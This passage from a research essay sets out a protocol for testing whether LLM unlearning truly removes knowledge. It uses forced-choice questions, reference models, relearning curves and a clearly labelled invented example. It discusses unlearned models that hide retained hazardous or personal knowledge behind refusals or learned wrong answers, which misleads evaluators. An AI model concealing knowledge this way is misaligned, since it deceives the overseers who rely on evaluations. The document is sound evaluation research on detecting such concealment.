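The tester first asks each open question normally and sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, wrong, declined and unusable. Declined replies include "I can't help with that" and "I don't know", because a developer can train a model to give either. The tester then asks each question again, this time requiring an answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses prompts ranging from one that favours leaving a question unanswered to one that forbids it.

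The second answer gives the first its meaning:

| First reply | Forced choice between true and false | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | Right more often than the reference model | Refusal hides knowledge |
| Declined | About as often as the reference model | Ignorance, or knowledge this test cannot reach |
| Wrong | Right more often than the reference model | A learned wrong answer hides knowledge |
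| Wrong | About as often as the reference model | Guessing |
| Any | Right less often than the reference model | The model avoids the truth |

These judgements apply to a set of facts, because a model can get a single answer right by luck. If it still declines to answer despite the instruction, the tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers.

Training a model to say "I don't know" can produce the first row. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that one such method made a model decline many open-ended questions about hazardous biology while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed high. They also asked the declined questions again. After RMU followed by "I don't know" training, a model declined 63% of questions the first time but only 26% both times. Answering on the second attempt doesn't prove knowledge, because the model may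 have invented the answer, so the tester has to check whether it is right.

Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option can also produce misleading results. Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often, but mainly because it came last, so their choice wasn't good evidence of ignorance. When Gu and colleagues replaced the option with "I like the weather in California", the models still chose it about as often. With the options shuffled, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

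Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, tested a method that hides facts about real people by training the model on false ones. The model then answered yes to every question about those people, whether the suggested answer was true or false. A tester who suggested only true answers would have concluded that the model knew all the facts being tested.

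Sun and colleagues' own method trains the model to give every multiple-choice option the same probability. The trained model declined 93% of open questions and got 19% of five-option questions right. When required to answer yes or no, it said yes to 78% of the true answers and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. Some knowledge may remain, but only 23 questions had true answers, and a model could partly guess a birthplace from a name. Because names give such clues, equal probabilities are the wrong target. A model that had never heard of Wilhelm Wattenbach would still give a German birthplace a higher probability than most, so equal probabilities could reveal that the developer had tried to remove knowledge of him.

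### Scoring the models alike and adding a relearning curve

The original, unlearned and reference models all take the same test, with the same prompts and scoring rules. For any measure, the share of the effect that remains is

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{\text{unlearned} - \text{reference}}{\text{original} - \text{reference}}$$

A share of 1 means unlearning changed nothing, and 0 means the unlearned model matches the reference model. The tester should train several reference models and treat differences smaller than the spread among these models as noise.

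The tester then trains copies of the unlearned and reference models a little further and repeats the measurements after, for example, 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. In one version, the copies train on other facts from the forget set, using both sentences of similar form and text on the same topic. In another, they train on the lighthouse fact itself to measure savings. As a control, the tester also teaches each model some new facts to check that it can still learn normally.

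### An invented example

All the figures in this table are invented to show how the protocol would score three unlearned models, the original model and the reference model on 200 facts. The first row is an ordinary forget-set score, which is the share of trained sentences a model can finish word for word after seeing the first three words.

| Measure | Original | A: wording suppressed | B: knowledge suppressed | C: knowledge absent | Reference |
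|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the trained sentence | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wording score, W | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Content score, K | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chooses the true paraphrase | 95% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers the inference question | 80% | 77% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Uses the fact in a task | 70% | 68% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Declines open questions | 1% | 2% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
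| Chooses the true paraphrase after 20 steps on other facts | 95% | 93% | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| Steps needed to relearn the fact | 0 | 0 | 30 | 200 | 200 |

The forget-set score is 0% for A, B and C, so it can't distinguish between three very different models. Model A has lost the wording but kept 96% of the original model's margin above 50% in choosing the truth, (93 − 50)/(95 − 50). That is a good result for song lyrics but a failure for a home address. ParaPO might produce a real model like A, since Chen and colleagues found that it lowers a text's probability most when the model had previously predicted the text well.

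Model B passes every test that uses only prompts. But after 20 steps of training on other facts, 87% of the original advantage is back, and its savings are 0.85. A developer who relied on the refusal rate would consider B the most successful of the three, although only C matches the reference model throughout.

With 200 facts, the margin of error around a true rate of 50% is about 7 percentage points, so the difference between B's 51% and C's 50% is too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting small remnants of knowledge would require many more facts.

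### Cost and missing reference models

The test items cost little to write and score. For *ReLearn*, writing variants of the questions and answers and then training the model took about 1.1 million input tokens, 310,000 output tokens and four hours. Scoring four statements for each of 200 facts takes 800 short passes through a model. The reference models and the relearning runs account for most of the cost. A developer with little money could drop the task and the free recall before dropping either of those.

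Large commercial models seldom have a reference model, but the random draw partly solves this by supplying a baseline. If developers add the invented facts during pretraining, a model that has truly lost them should choose the trained version about half of the time. *Hubble* shows that inserting facts this way is feasible on a smaller scale. It inserted each text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. For some items, it inserted one of two paraphrases and tested which one the model preferred.

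Results on planted facts may not carry over to knowledge the model absorbed from thousands of web pages, which may be harder to remove. For such knowledge, testers have only partial substitutes for a reference model. One is to compare the forget set with matched text that the model has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) used this approach on Wikipedia and found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings from unseen text about 24% as often as endings from its training data. The unseen endings it reproduced were predictable without memorization. Another substitute, from *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), divides the probability of a continuation after its original opening by its probability without that opening. A common phrase scores low because it is likely even without the opening. Both methods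 help score wording, but neither shows what a model could work out without the hazardous knowledge.

### Test items that leak into training

Published items will eventually end up in training data, and seeing a question just once can raise a model's accuracy, as happened on three of the test sets planted in *Hubble*. A leaked paraphrase is worse for this protocol than for most because the content score assumes that the model has never seen the second wording.

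Testers can publish the program that generates the items but keep the items private, drawing new names and details for each evaluation. The developer should not see the paraphrases before unlearning, or they may end up in the forget set. Searching the training data for leaks helps but is not enough, because an exact search misses a sentence with different punctuation. Nik Khah found that two of twelve altered quotations, written to be new, were already on the web.

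### Do paraphrase tests already suffice?

Paraphrased questions are enough for some purposes. A developer who only wants to know whether a model still gives a fact when the question is reworded can ask about it in several new ways and compare the answers with a reference model's. That would expose Model A without any methods from psychology. Benchmarks such as DUSK and SUITE already do much of this, and scoring a model by its worst result across many paraphrases makes the test stricter.

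Paraphrased questions would not separate B from C, because both fail them at the same rate as the reference model. They also cannot show whether a model that answers correctly has lost the wording, which is what a songwriter wants to know. Without a matched false statement, a high probability for the paraphrase might only mean that the model has become familiar with Orla Venn and flood records in general. The protocol improves on a good paraphrase test mainly through the relearning curve and the random draw, neither of which depends on fuzzy-trace theory.

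### The result that would make the theory unnecessary

Fuzzy-trace theory is useful here only if wording and content behave as separate kinds of memory. To check this, researchers could run the protocol on many models, varying the unlearning method, its strength and the number of times each sentence appeared in training, and plot W against K. If all the points fell on a single rising curve, one underlying strength of memory would explain both scores without the theory.

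There would be evidence for two traces if one treatment lowered the wording score W without changing the knowledge score K, and another lowered K without changing W. Methods like ParaPO may already do the first. The second treatment would leave a model able to recite "Orla Venn kept the town's flood records in a disused lighthouse" but unable to say where the records were. No unlearning experiment has clearly produced such a model.

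Word overlap might explain even two separate scores more simply than a distinction between wording and meaning. The false statement about the windmill shares nearly all its words with the trained sentence, while the true paraphrase shares far fewer. If unlearning lowered each statement's probability in proportion to the words it shared with the forget set, the probability of the windmill statement would fall further than that of the paraphrase. A count of shared words would then predict the results as well as fuzzy-trace theory does, and testers could use the count instead.
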